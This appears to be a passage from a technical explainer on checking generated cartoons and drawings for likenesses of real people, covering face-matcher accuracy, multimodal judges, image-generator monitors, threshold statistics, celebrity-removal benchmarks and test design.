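StyleID ranked the right person first slightly more often than ArcFace, but accepted only half as many likenesses. The way the researchers set the threshold can explain both results. If StyleID gives a few pairs of strangers' photographs a similarity of 0.6, the threshold has to be above 0.6 to keep false matches rare. A cartoon that scores 0.5 with the right person and at most 0.3 with everyone else would then come first in the search, but StyleID would reject it because 0.5 is below the threshold.

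StyleID might therefore do much better with a threshold set on drawings, as its score of 83.2% at the same nominal FPR in Yun and colleagues' own test suggests. But a service that used one threshold for both photographs and drawings would get results similar to Dai and colleagues', and would miss more cartoons if it replaced ArcFace with StyleID.

StyleID's training on one photograph per person may also have contributed. In Yun and colleagues' benchmark, each true match pairs a stylized picture with the photograph it came from, so the two can share a pose or hairstyle. Dai and colleagues used people with many photographs, and for the ranking they compared each anime picture with an average of the person's photographs. A matcher that had learned to rely on hair or pose would do worse there and on LFW, which pairs different photographs of the same person. Unfamiliar generators can't be the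 main cause, because StyleID's training included pictures from both InstantID and InfiniteYou.

The ArcFace model that Dai and colleagues retrained also shows the danger of training on too few sources, although they had a competing method to promote. It did slightly better on images from InstantID, the generator it was trained on, but 20 percentage points worse on images from the others.

### Correcting ArcFace from the inside

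Dai and colleagues' own method, AIFR, leaves ArcFace unchanged and corrects its intermediate results. Partway through ArcFace, the face is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each described by 256 numbers. A small added network proposes a correction for every cell, and the rest of ArcFace then computes the embedding as usual:

$$\hat z = F_{\text{rest}}(H+\Delta H),\qquad \Delta H = s\,(M\odot R)$$

Here *H* is the grid, *R* contains the proposed corrections, and *M* gives each cell a weight between 0 and 1 that multiplies its correction. The overall strength *s*, also between 0 and 1, lets the network correct a heavily stylized face more than a mild one. The training target blends the embedding of a paired photograph of the person (30%) with the average embedding of several photographs (70%). This should make the added network depend less than StyleID on the hair or expression in a single picture.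 A further loss penalizes changes to embeddings that were already close to the target.

AIFR, trained on the same 400 people as the retrained ArcFace, accepted 92.5% of the InstantID likenesses at an FPR of one in 10,000. On the three other generators it accepted 60.2%, and its gain over the original ArcFace fell from 17 percentage points to 8. Those generators are all designed to preserve a supplied face, so the test doesn't show how well AIFR would work on pictures from a general editor such as Flux.2.

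In a separate comparison that pooled all four anime generators, Dai and colleagues retrained all of ArcFace with AIFR's training goals, and the retrained matcher accepted only 27.2% of the likenesses. When they left ArcFace fixed, the system accepted 61.4% with the correction made just before the final embedding and 65.7% with it made on the 14 by 14 grid. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping ArcFace fixed, at least with so few people to learn from.

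AIFR's embeddings also remain comparable with those a service has already stored. Switching to StyleID means computing a new embedding for every reference photograph, because its embeddings are not comparable with the old ones. This would be quick for most watchlists. At ArcFace's 15 milliseconds per face, 10,000 photographs would take two and a half minutes, and even a much slower network would finish within hours. A service that has deleted the photographs and kept only the embeddings would need a new photograph of everyone on the watchlist.

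## Recognizing a person from the whole picture

A court recognized Muhammad Ali in *Playgirl*'s drawing partly from the verse beside it. A face matcher can't use the verse because it crops the picture to the face before comparing anything. The crop also removes the clothes, posture, setting and much of the hair, all of which viewers use, especially when the drawn face is only a few lines.

A service can treat each cue as evidence by asking how many times more common it is in pictures of the person than in pictures of other people. This number is the cue's *likelihood ratio*, *L*. If the cues are independent, the odds that the picture shows the person are

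$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times L_{\text{face}}\times L_{\text{hat}}\times L_{\text{caption}}$$

In an invented example, a service handles one picture of the singer Greta for every 10,000 of other people. A cartoon has a face somewhat like hers (*L* = 20), which raises the odds that it shows Greta from 1 to 10,000 to 1 to 500. The figure wears the red top hat that Greta wears on stage (*L* = 100), so the odds become 1 to 5. A caption quotes her best-known song (*L* = 50), which brings the odds to 10 to 1. With the hat alone, the strongest of the three cues, the odds would have been only 1 to 100.

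But the cues may not be independent. If nearly every fan who draws herself in the hat also quotes the song, the caption adds almost no evidence beyond the hat, and the odds stay near 1 to 5. A check that multiplies the three numbers anyway will misidentify many fans as Greta.

### Names and pictures in CLIP

CLIP, the model that StyleID adapts, is a *semantic encoder*. One of its networks embeds the whole picture and another embeds the caption. Training moves each picture's embedding toward that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Captions often name public figures, so the picture network can reduce its loss by using anything that tends to appear with a name, such as a face, a hat or a slogan on a podium. Since people also caption cartoons, names become linked with drawings too.

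Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) looked for these links inside CLIP in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. A *neuron* here is a single number that the network computes for every image. They found neurons that responded to one subject in photographs, in drawings and in pictures of the written name. Donald Trump was the only person with a neuron in every version of CLIP they examined. His neuron responded strongly to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, and to hats with his slogan.

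To measure how specific the Trump neuron was, they labeled about 650 images by hand. More than 90% of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. That standard is too loose for an output check, because it also counts images of other people wearing a hat associated with him. The neuron responded more weakly to Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who had worked with Trump. CLIP represents most of the people it can recognize with a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated one.

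CLIP also recognizes the setting. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same research, reports that CLIP could often identify staff members' own photographs as coming from San Francisco, and sometimes could identify the neighbourhood.

A service can use CLIP to name a person without any reference photographs. It embeds every name on its watchlist as text and picks the one closest to the picture. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) describes a test of this method on photographs of celebrities. The best version picked the right name 59.2% of the time from a list of 100, 43.3% from 1,000 and 42.2% from 2,000, while guessing would succeed 1% of the time or less. CLIP had therefore learned many celebrities' appearance from captions alone.

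Captions seldom name private people, so the service has to compare the picture with a reference photograph, and CLIP does this badly. Before retraining, CLIP had a true positive rate of 0.256 on the unseen people in Yun and colleagues' benchmark, at a 1% false positive rate. This was only a third of ArcFace's rate. CLIP was also well behind ArcFace on unseen styles, at 0.521, and on unseen generators, at 0.213.

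This is probably because CLIP embeds everything in the picture, including the medium. That would explain why, when Yun and colleagues searched the artists' sketches, CLIP did far better starting from a sketch than from a photograph. SigLIP2, another semantic encoder, showed the same pattern, with 38% from a sketch and 2% from a photograph. If the collection has one photograph per person and the encoder groups pictures by medium, a photograph's nearest neighbours are other photographs, all of the wrong people. A sketch has other sketches of the same person nearby, probably with the same hair and pose.

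### Famous faces and unknown ones

Newer *multimodal language models*, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, which take pictures and text and answer in words, also do better with famous faces than unknown ones. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed several models a face and asked which of four other faces was the same person. Some faces belonged to celebrities the model could name, and others to invented people. The researchers used one image generator to make new pictures of both groups in different poses, lighting and surroundings. All the faces were of East Asian men, so the models couldn't rely on gender or ethnicity.

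They also compared the model's internal representations of the faces directly, without asking for an answer. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Model | Answer, known faces | Answer, unknown faces | Internal comparison, known | Internal comparison, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion parameters | 77.1% | 41.1% | 97.2% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 84.2% | 56.9% | 93.2% | 73.4% |
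| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 83.9% | 65.7% | 92.8% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 50.4% | 36.5% | 51.8% | 42.1% |

Shahgir and colleagues conclude that the models turn a known face into a name and compare names, a shortcut that doesn't work for strangers. The table is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. For the largest Qwen model, the gap between known and unknown faces is about as wide in the internal comparison (19 percentage points) as in the answers (18). The name may already influence the internal representations, or the invented men may look more alike than the celebrities, which would make them harder to tell apart by any method.

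Models also differ in which famous people they can name. Shahgir and colleagues chose East Asian men because the models recognized these celebrities more consistently than those from other groups, such as African men. They left InternVL3.5 out of the face test because it recognized so few celebrities. An earlier small test, *Benchmarking Large and Small MLLMs* (2025), found that LLaVA-NeXT named five of nine Western celebrities and failed on Asian ones. GPT-4o described the celebrities' appearance but named none of them, which could reflect a policy against identifying people rather than an inability. A service that relies on a model to name people therefore has to test the model on every person on the watchlist, and again whenever the service changes the model.

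A face matcher is still much better than a multimodal language model at deciding whether two photographs show the same person. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested 27 open models on six standard collections. The best model averaged 81.1% accuracy, and the face matcher averaged 97.3%. When the photographs were 30 years apart, the same model got 66.0% right, against 98.3% for the matcher. In another test, the model's accuracy ranged from 60% on African faces to 77% on white ones, while the matcher stayed above 97% for every group.

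The test was somewhat unfair to the general models because it used cropped faces, which showed no clothing or setting. It also left out commercial models, for licensing reasons, and newer ones such as Qwen3-VL. But Qwen3-VL also trailed a specialized matcher at matching ordinary photographs with infrared and thermal ones in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2026). Thermal imaging changes a face differently than a cartoon does, so this is only indirect evidence about drawings.

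Combining the two kinds of model may work better than using either alone. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel cite a 2025 study by Redwan Sony and colleagues in which adding general models to face matchers improved accuracy. Poh and colleagues' best system for painted portraits also combined the two.

### Qwen3-VL as a judge of generated pictures

In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) used a version of Qwen3-VL to do much the same job as an output check. They work for Sony, which has an interest in the topic because it owns film, music and game rights. In March 2026 they sent 14 image generators 1,809 requests covering 201 celebrities, fictional characters and company logos. Some requests named the subject and others only described it. The researchers then gave Qwen3-VL each picture without the request, and it reported whether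 the picture contained anyone or anything famous and, if so, the name.

Before using the judge, Hoag and colleagues tested it on 14,809 pictures that people had labeled by hand. About 60% were generated, and they had requested roughly a third of those as cartoons. The judge agreed with the labels on 67.7% of the pictures and had an *F1 score* of 71.3%. This score combines correct detections (*TP*), false alarms (*FP*) and misses (*FN*):

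$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

The judge's error rates follow from these two figures. An accuracy of 67.7% means about 4,780 errors, and with that many errors, an F1 of 71.3% requires about 5,940 correct detections. People had found the intended subject in 6,885 pictures, so the judge detected about 86% of them and missed about 945. The remaining 3,840 or so errors were false alarms, on 48% of the other 7,924 pictures. A judge that flagged every picture would have an F1 of 63.5%, not far below 71.3%.

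Some of those false alarms were probably correct identifications. The people recorded only whether a picture showed its intended subject, while the judge had to report anybody famous. If a web search for one actor returned a photograph of another, and the judge named the second actor, that answer would count as a false alarm.

Ordinary faces also seem to cause false alarms far less than 48% of the time. When the requests described a celebrity without giving the name, the judge reported something famous in only 7–8% of the pictures on average. Hoag and colleagues note that some of the descriptions were rather generic, so the generators may often have drawn nobody in particular. Even if all the judge's reports were false alarms, they came from fewer than 10% of the pictures.

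When the judge correctly detected a single subject, it gave the right name 89.6% of the time. If that rate holds for all its detections, it detected and correctly named about 77% of the subjects. The published scores combine real people with characters and logos, and cartoons with photorealistic pictures, so the rate for cartoons of real people could be quite different.

Hoag and colleagues show the results for one real actor, Daniel Craig, next to those for the superhero Wonder Woman. Each generator received four requests for each of them, two with the name and two without.

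| Outcome of 56 requests | Daniel Craig | Wonder Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Generator refused | 7 | 15 |
| Judge found the subject | 19 | 40 |
| Judge did not find the subject | 30 | 1 |

The judge found Wonder Woman in 40 of the 41 pictures that the generators returned, but Craig in only 19 of 49. Nobody labeled these pictures by hand, so the judge may have missed Craig in some of the other 30. Hoag and colleagues write that the judge got most of the obvious cases right.

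Costume is a likely reason for the difference. A tiara and a lasso identify Wonder Woman whatever her face looks like, whereas Craig has to be recognized mostly by his face. In *Comics for Everyone* (2023), CLIP identified comic-strip characters from short written descriptions of their clothes and build. It chose only among the characters of one strip at a time, and such descriptions are usually enough to tell them apart.

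In a check for real people, the same cue causes both false matches and missed ones. If a user asks for a picture of herself dressed as a famous singer, the check may match it to the singer. Hoag and colleagues' judge could give only one name per picture, so it may label a real actor in a superhero costume as the superhero. Writing in the picture can cause similar errors. Goh and colleagues found that CLIP can classify an object by a word placed over it, so a check might treat a singer's name on a fan's T-shirt as evidence that the fan is the singer.

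The study's results for less famous people also depend on the judge. It identified well-known subjects 1.7 times as often as obscure ones, and Hoag and colleagues acknowledge that part of this gap may come from the judge failing to recognize the obscure ones. When the judge reports no likeness of a little-known actor, the generator may still have drawn him recognizably.

### OpenAI's monitor

OpenAI uses a multimodal model to check pictures before users see them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the process:

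1. A language model checks the written request and refuses it if it violates OpenAI's policies.
2. A second model, the monitor, checks the text and any pictures that reach the image generator. OpenAI trained it to reason about the intent of a request as well as about the policies.
3. The monitor checks the finished picture and blocks it if it violates a policy.

OpenAI doesn't mention comparing faces with reference photographs. Unlike a face matcher, the monitor checks whether a picture breaks the rules, so it may recognize a celebrity in a harmless cartoon and still let the picture through.

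The published failure rates come from requests that OpenAI designed to produce forbidden pictures. OpenAI counts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a category called "Other", along with religious figures, religious satire, attempts to get around the safeguards and some other kinds of request. ChatGPT Images 2.5 has two models, Sunburst and Flare.

| Result in the "Other" category | Sunburst | Flare | ChatGPT Images 2.0 |
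|---|---|---|---|
| Generated a safe picture | 74.5% | 77.9% | 72.3% |
| Blocked | 23.9% | 20.6% | 25.6% |
| Showed an unsafe picture | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

The 1.64% looks small partly because three quarters of the requests produced a harmless picture anyway. Among the rest, about 6% got through for Sunburst and 7% for Flare. The improvement over the previous version could be due to chance.

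None of these figures gives a rate for real people. If requests about real people made up a tenth of the category and accounted for all its failures, Sunburst would have shown an unsafe picture for 16% of those requests. If none of the failures involved real people, the rate would be zero. An automated grader decided which pictures were unsafe, and OpenAI warns that the grader's labels may contain errors. If neither the grader nor the monitor recognizes the person in a cartoon, the test may count the cartoon as safe.

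OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) gives separate results for checks on the request and on the picture. In standard mode, the grader found 685 forbidden pictures. The picture check caught 87.3% of them, the request check caught 77.2%, and together they caught 96.1%. In thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it draws, the picture check caught 76.9%, the request check 47.8%, and the two together 87.5%. Each check caught pictures that the other missed, which is a good argument for using the request as evidence. These results cover every kind of forbidden picture, and OpenAI doesn't break them down for real people either. Neither card reports how often the checks block harmless pictures.

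According to Hoag and colleagues, Google's guidelines also describe safeguards for celebrities that apply to both requests and finished pictures. They add that, as of March 2026, developers typically did not disclose the details of such safeguards.

### Finding out why a check flagged a picture

A face matcher's decision is easy to repeat, because the same network gives the same two pictures the same score, and a reviewer can look at the reference photograph. A multimodal model may explain its decision in words, but the explanation can be wrong. When Shahgir and colleagues told the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason step by step about random shapes that have no name, its accuracy fell from 57% to 38%. They attribute such drops to invented descriptions that mislead the model. On unknown faces, reasoning changed its accuracy by only two percentage points. Even so, a reviewer who reads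 that a cartoon "has the singer's distinctive jaw" can't assume that the jaw influenced the decision.

A service can get better evidence by running the model again on parts of the picture.

| Whole picture | Face only | Face covered | Likely basis for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greta | Greta | Nobody | Her face |
| Greta | Nobody | Greta | The hat, caption or setting |
| Greta | Nobody | Nobody | A combination of cues |
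| Greta | Greta | Greta | The face and the other cues each suffice |

The second row needs a human reviewer because the picture could show either Greta with a badly drawn face or a fan wearing her hat. The test with drawings of strangers that helps with anime styles would also work here, with the strangers drawn in the same hat and setting.

The whole-picture model can also shorten the face matcher's search. At a 1% false positive rate, comparing a cartoon with 10,000 people on a watchlist produces about 100 false matches. If the whole-picture model first picks three candidates and the matcher checks only those, the chance of a false match is about 3%. It will be somewhat higher in practice because the model may pick people who look alike. The service could use a more lenient threshold for these few comparisons and match many cartoons that a search of the whole list would miss.

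This doesn't help a private person, whom the model can't name. If somebody turns a classmate's photograph into a cartoon, the uploaded photograph is the best evidence. A monitor that sees both pictures can treat the cartoon as probably showing the person in the photograph without recognizing her. It still can't determine who she is or whether she agreed. If the user uploads no photograph, the service needs a reference photograph of her and a face matcher that works on drawings.

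## Setting the threshold and testing the whole check

Whatever evidence a service combines, it has to decide how high a score must be before it blocks a picture or sends it to a reviewer. The right threshold depends on how many people are on the watchlist. If the comparisons are independent and share one false positive rate (FPR), a picture of somebody who isn't on a list of *N* people causes a false alarm with probability

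$$1-(1-\text{FPR})^N$$

1 − FPR is the chance that one comparison correctly rejects the stranger, and its *N*th power is the chance that all *N* comparisons do. The table gives the results for a list of 1,000 people. For the cartoons of unseen people in Yun and colleagues' benchmark, the last two columns show the share that ArcFace and StyleID accepted at each FPR.

| FPR | Chance of a false alarm per picture | False alarms per million pictures | ArcFace | StyleID |
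|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.996% | Nearly 1,000,000 | 76.5% | 90.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 632,000 | 70.5% | 84.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 95,000 | 65.3% | 83.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | Unknown | Unknown |

If the check compares each picture with a list of 1,000 people, a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% per comparison causes a false alarm on almost every picture. Even at an FPR of one in a million, most alarms can be false. Suppose a million pictures show nobody on the list, another 1,000 show somebody on it, and the check catches 60% of those 1,000. It then raises about 1,600 alarms, of which only 600 are correct.

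The formula overstates how many pictures cause an alarm because real comparisons aren't independent. A bland anime face may resemble dozens of people on the list at once, so the false matches are concentrated in fewer pictures. The average number of false matches per picture is still *N* × FPR.

A service that tolerates one false alarm in 10,000 pictures, and checks each picture against 1,000 names, needs an FPR of about one in ten million per comparison. If a tester finds no false matches in *n* independent comparisons, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, so confirming that FPR takes 30 million comparisons without a false match. Comparing 30,000 drawings of strangers with all 1,000 reference photographs would supply that many, although they wouldn't be fully independent.

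### One threshold or several

A small change in the threshold can greatly change the FPR, because the threshold lies far into the upper tail of strangers' scores. Suppose these scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.08. At a threshold of 0.43, about one comparison in a million gives a false match. At 0.35, about one in 11,000 does, nearly 90 times as many.

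Lowering the threshold for drawings therefore produces many more false matches. Suppose a service with 1,000 names on its list handles 900,000 photorealistic pictures and 100,000 drawings, and strangers' scores have the same distribution in both. Suppose also that photorealistic likenesses score 0.70 on average and drawn ones 0.40, each with a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Threshold | Photorealistic likenesses caught | Drawn likenesses caught | False alarms per million pictures |
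|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 for everything | 99.7% | 38% | 1,000 |
| 0.35 for everything | Nearly 100% | 69% | 85,000 |
| 0.43 for photorealistic pictures, 0.35 for drawings | 99.7% | 69% | 9,400 |

Separate thresholds catch as many drawings as the low threshold alone does, with about a ninth of the false alarms. But the service needs software to tell drawings from photorealistic pictures, and that software will make mistakes. If it labels 1% of the photorealistic pictures as drawings, the lower threshold adds about 750 false alarms, nearly doubling the number from photorealistic pictures.

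Finer labels such as "anime" or "watercolour" may not help much either. Among the methods Lu and Zhou compared, the average ArcFace similarity for anime was about 0.75 for one and about 0.09 for another. A threshold that suits one generator's anime could be far too high or too low for another's.

A service doesn't need style labels if it compares each score with the same picture's other scores. Suppose a cartoon scores 0.38 with Anna, and its scores with everyone else on the list average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.08. Anna's score is then about four standard deviations above the average. If a generic anime face also scores 0.38 with Anna but averages 0.22 with everyone else, with the same standard deviation, her score is only two standard deviations above the average. This comparison removes some false matches caused by generic faces, but not those caused by strangers who really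 look like Anna.

The service could also block drawings above 0.43 automatically and have people review those between 0.35 and 0.43. In the example, the reviewers would get about 8,400 false alarms, which would take 70 hours at 30 seconds each. If 1,000 of the drawings did show people on the list, about 310 of those would also score in this range, so roughly one in 28 reviewed drawings would be a real match. Review is worthwhile if catching one more likeness justifies the time spent on 28 reviews.

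Reviewers will probably make more mistakes than the volunteers in a study that pairs random strangers. Many of the pairs in such a study look nothing alike, whereas the matcher has scored every stranger in the middle band as similar to someone on the list.

### Faces that the detector misses

No threshold helps if the detector misses the face, because the matcher then produces no score. Suppose viewers recognize the person in 100 drawings. The detector finds 90 of the faces, and the matcher accepts 60% of those. The check catches 54 likenesses, and even a perfect matcher would catch only 90.

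The multiplication works only if the 60% is measured on faces the detector found. Suppose a tester instead marks all 100 faces by hand and the matcher accepts 56, including two of the ten the detector would have missed. Multiplying 56% by 90% gives about 50%, below the true 54%, because the faces that are hard to find are also harder to match.

In *Bringing Cartoons to Life*, Jha, Agarwal and Agarwal (2018) measured how often three detectors, MTCNN, HOG and Haar, find cartoon faces. They used 500 colour pictures, five for each of 100 public figures, from a collection that includes caricatures and comics. MTCNN is a neural network that they trained on photographs. The other two look for simpler patterns, HOG for edges and Haar for areas of light and dark.

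| Detector | Marked only the right face | Marked the right face and wrong regions | Missed the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 78.2% | 12.8% | 9.0% |
| HOG | 70.5% | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| Haar | 57.2% | 8.4% | 34.4% |

By Jha and colleagues' definitions, MTCNN found about 91% of the faces. The first of these rates, which they call the true positive rate, is 78% because it leaves out pictures where MTCNN found the right face but also marked wrong regions. On frontal faces, MTCNN marked fewer wrong regions (4.9%) but missed slightly more faces (11.4%), possibly by chance.

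Wrong regions and extra faces also raise the chance of a false alarm, because the matcher compares each one with the whole watchlist. At an FPR of one in a million and with 1,000 names on the watchlist, that chance is about 2% for a cartoon crowd of 20 people and 0.1% for a portrait.

Jha and colleagues tested recognition using face boxes that people had marked by hand, because the detectors had found no face in some pictures. Their recognition scores therefore don't include detection failures and would overstate the accuracy of a complete system. Current detectors probably miss fewer cartoon faces than those of 2018, but readers of such studies still need to know whether the scores include detection failures.

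*Impact of Facial Tattoos and Paintings on Face Recognition Systems* (2021) reports detection separately from matching. Each of the three detectors failed on more than 10% of pictures in which tattoos or paint covered a large part of the face. Many of the failures involved markings around the eyes. These were real faces with normal proportions, so surface changes alone can make a detector fail, and cartoons often change the proportions as well.

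Retraining on artificial art helps with this stage, as it does with matching. *ArtFacePoints* (2022) trained software to find facial landmarks in paintings and prints, using annotated artworks and restyled, distorted photographs. *Improving Object Detection in Art Images Using Only Style Transfer* (2021) trained a detector of whole people on restyled photographs. With more than 32,000 training pictures, the detector beat the previous best result on a collection of artworks by ten percentage points, without training on any of it. Versions with too little training marked far too many people.

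A person detector could serve as a backup. If it finds a person but the face detector finds no face, the service can send the picture to a whole-picture model or a reviewer instead of letting it pass unchecked.

### Celebrity classifiers as a test of removal

Some researchers try to prevent likenesses earlier, by changing a generator so that it no longer draws certain celebrities. They often test the result with a *celebrity classifier*, software that finds a face and names the celebrity it most resembles. If the software misses a face, the test counts that image as a success.

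*MACE* (2024) introduced a widely reused version of the test. It covers 200 celebrities, 100 to remove and 100 to keep, and uses the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, an open-source classifier. The researchers chose these celebrities because the classifier recognized more than 99% of the portraits that Stable Diffusion 1.4, a generator from 2022, drew of them. They then used five requests, including one for a sketch and one for an oil painting, to get 25 pictures of each person from the changed generator.

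The overall score combines *A*ₑ, the share of pictures in which the classifier still names the removed celebrity, with *A*ₛ, the share in which it correctly names a celebrity the researchers wanted to keep:

$$H=\frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{1-A_e}+\dfrac{1}{A_s}}$$

The formula counts every unrecognized picture of a removed celebrity as a success. The unchanged generator has an *A*ₛ of 93.9%. If it returned a blank picture whenever a user asked for a removed celebrity and otherwise worked as before, *A*ₑ would be 0 and the score would be 96.8%. That is higher than the 89.8% scored by *MACE*'s own method, which draws a different person instead.

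A separate count of faces reveals the difference. *Set You Straight* (2025) gives these results for the 100 removed celebrities:

| Removal method | Classifier still names the celebrity | Pictures with a clear face |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| MACE | 4.3% | 98.2% |
| ESD-u | 4.1% | 47.2% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 71.8% |

MACE and ESD-u have similar removal rates, but more than half of ESD-u's pictures have no clear face. If ESD-u's 4.1% is a share of all its pictures, the classifier still named the celebrity in about 8.6% of those with a clear face, twice MACE's rate. UCE has the best removal rate of the three but did the most damage to ordinary pictures. Its FID, a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, rose from 14 to 107.

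The results for the unchanged generator suggest that sketches and paintings rarely misled the classifier. It failed on 3.5% of that generator's pictures, and two fifths of the pictures were sketches or oil paintings. Even if every failure was in one of those two styles, the classifier still recognized about 91% of the sketches and paintings. But the pictures showed celebrities whom the classifier recognizes well, and the sketches came from one old generator, so the result is weak evidence about heavily stylized anime or less famous people.

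Han and Li (2026), in *ForceForget*, used the same classifier for the opposite purpose, to test whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 could still draw recognizable people after they had changed it to stop it producing nudity. They requested 2,750 pictures of 110 celebrities, the 100 that the MACE researchers had wanted to keep and 10 others. The classifier identified the right person in 90.7% of the pictures, the second-best result among the methods they compared.

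This test counts an unrecognized picture as a failure. But the classifier had also failed on 6.1% of the unchanged generator's pictures of the 100 celebrities in the MACE test, so well over half of Han and Li's 9.3% may be unrelated to their method. They also warn that their kind of training can push a generator toward cartoon-like pictures, so some of the unrecognized pictures could be cartoons in which a viewer would still recognize the celebrity.

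| What happened | Classifier's result | Removal test | Retention test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator drew somebody else | Another name | Success | Failure |
| The generator drew no usable face | No face found | Success, but the picture is damaged | Failure |
| The detector missed a recognizable face | No face found | Wrongly a success | Wrongly a failure |
| The style misled the classifier | Another name | Wrongly a success | Wrongly a failure |

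Han and Li make part of this distinction in their sample pictures. Red boxes mark pictures where the classifier found no face, and orange boxes mark pictures where the right name was not among its top five guesses. The 90.7% figure combines the two kinds of failure.

*SELECT* (2025) also counts how often the removed celebrity is among the classifier's first three or five guesses, but this helps only a little because it reveals faint likenesses and not undetected faces. *UnHype* (2026) relies on the GIPHY classifier for all its accuracy figures on celebrities. *Z-Erase* (2026) criticizes studies that use detectors as the only test, because detectors can miss a subtle likeness or fail to distinguish clean removal from a damaged picture. In that study, people also compared pictures from several methods without knowing which method had made them.

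### Building the test set

Testing an output check also requires people to judge the pictures. *How Private is Private?* (2026), a study of software that alters faces to make them unrecognizable, has a questionnaire that would suit drawings well. Participants first judge the altered pictures without seeing the originals, so that the originals can't influence them. They then see an original beside its altered version and mark whether age, gender, ethnicity and expression still match. Finally, they answer whether the two show the same person, and can choose "unsure".

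The ticks help separate a likeness from a general resemblance. If participants tick gender and ethnicity for a cartoon but answer "different people", the generator probably reproduced those coarse features but not the individual face. Testers should report results separately for drawings that receive "unsure" answers.

For people who aren't famous, the best judges are those who know them. Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, recruited ten people and let only those people and their acquaintances judge the pictures. The raters made around 1,000 choices between pairs of pictures, based on likeness, picture quality and how well each picture followed the request, so the choices don't measure likeness alone. The study also comes from Phota Labs, whose own product ranked first.

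The tester should report results separately for each kind of depiction, such as anime, watercolour, caricature, profile and masked face. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compared six models with people's judgments of how similar faces look, and warns that results from one kind of face image may not hold for another.

Results should also be reported separately by face size and number of edits. In Ren and colleagues' tests of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, average similarity to the person fell from about 0.71 for large faces to 0.56 for faces less than a tenth of the picture's height, and from about 0.71 to 0.53 over four successive edits. Part of these declines may come from the generator losing the likeness and part from the matcher, so viewers need to judge small and repeatedly edited faces as well.

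Results by demographic group matter for false matches as well as for misses. Suppose 90% of pictures show people from groups with an FPR of one in a million, and the other 10% show people from a group with an FPR of one in 100,000. The smaller group then accounts for more than half of the false matches, which a single average would not show.

A test needs two kinds of different-person pairs. Ordinary pictures of strangers give the FPR for the watchlist formula. Lookalikes, people of the same gender, age and ethnicity with similar hair, show whether the matcher recognizes individual faces. A generator should draw the lookalikes in the same style as the people on the list. The FPR for lookalikes will be much higher, so using it in the formula would overestimate the number of false alarms.

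The tester should choose the threshold on one set of people and generators and measure the results on another. True positive rates fell a long way on unseen generators, so the second set should include at least one general image editor that doesn't start from a face matcher. The service would also have to repeat this part of the test whenever its users get a new generator.

### Match-rate curves and confidence intervals

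An average similarity can't show how many likenesses a check will catch. Suppose four watercolours of a person each score 0.45, while four anime pictures score 0.80, 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. Both styles average 0.45. At a threshold of 0.4, the matcher accepts all the watercolours and half the anime pictures. At 0.5, it still accepts half the anime pictures but none of the watercolours.

Ren and colleagues therefore calculate a match rate at many thresholds:

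$$R(\tau)=\frac{\text{number of pictures with a similarity of at least }\tau}{\text{number of pictures}}$$

Plotting *R* against the threshold τ gives a *match-rate curve*. The systems compared differed little at low thresholds, where the matcher accepted most pictures, but differed much more above 0.6. A comparison at a single low threshold would have made them look almost equally good.

Ren and colleagues use the curve to judge generators, but it also works for an output check if viewers recognized the person in every picture. The curve then shows the true positive rate at every threshold. Undetected faces should stay in the denominator, so the curve in the earlier example starts at 90% instead of 100%. A second curve for strangers shows the false positive rate, so a service can compare the two rates at each threshold.

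Each curve also needs a margin of error, which the tester can calculate with the *bootstrap*. The tester draws many new samples from the original data, with repeats allowed, recalculates the result for each sample and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of these results. Ren and colleagues resampled the individual votes in their preference study. Resampling votes probably makes the results look more certain than they are, because the roughly 1,000 votes concerned only ten people.

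Suppose a test has ten drawings each of 50 people, and the matcher accepts every drawing of 30 of them and none of the other 20. The true positive rate is 60%. Resampling the 500 drawings gives a 95% interval of about 56% to 64%. Resampling the 50 people gives about 46% to 74%, which is more realistic because further drawings of the same people would add almost no information. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore usually add people before adding drawings per person.

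### Blocked satire and stored faces

A check can identify the right person and still block a picture that the service allows. Suppose users request 400 drawings of politicians on the watchlist, all of which the service's rules allow as satire. If the service blocks every match, a matcher that recognizes 38% of drawings blocks about 152 of them, and a better matcher that recognizes 69% blocks about 276. None of these count as false positives, because the matcher identified the right person. The test set therefore needs satirical drawings with a second label for whether the service allows each one, and the tester should report how many allowed pictures the check blocks.

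Reviewers can reduce these errors. A politician's staff can confirm that a cartoon shows the politician, but they have an interest in having it removed, so someone else should decide whether it is satire.

A watchlist also requires the people it protects to hand over biometric data. Ren and colleagues discuss this problem with Phota's stored identity profiles and call for consent, limits on access, and ways to withdraw permission and delete a profile. The same safeguards make sense for a watchlist. A celebrity's photographs are already public, but a teenager who wants protection from her classmates' cartoons would have to give her facial data to every service her classmates might use, and she can't change her face if somebody steals the data.

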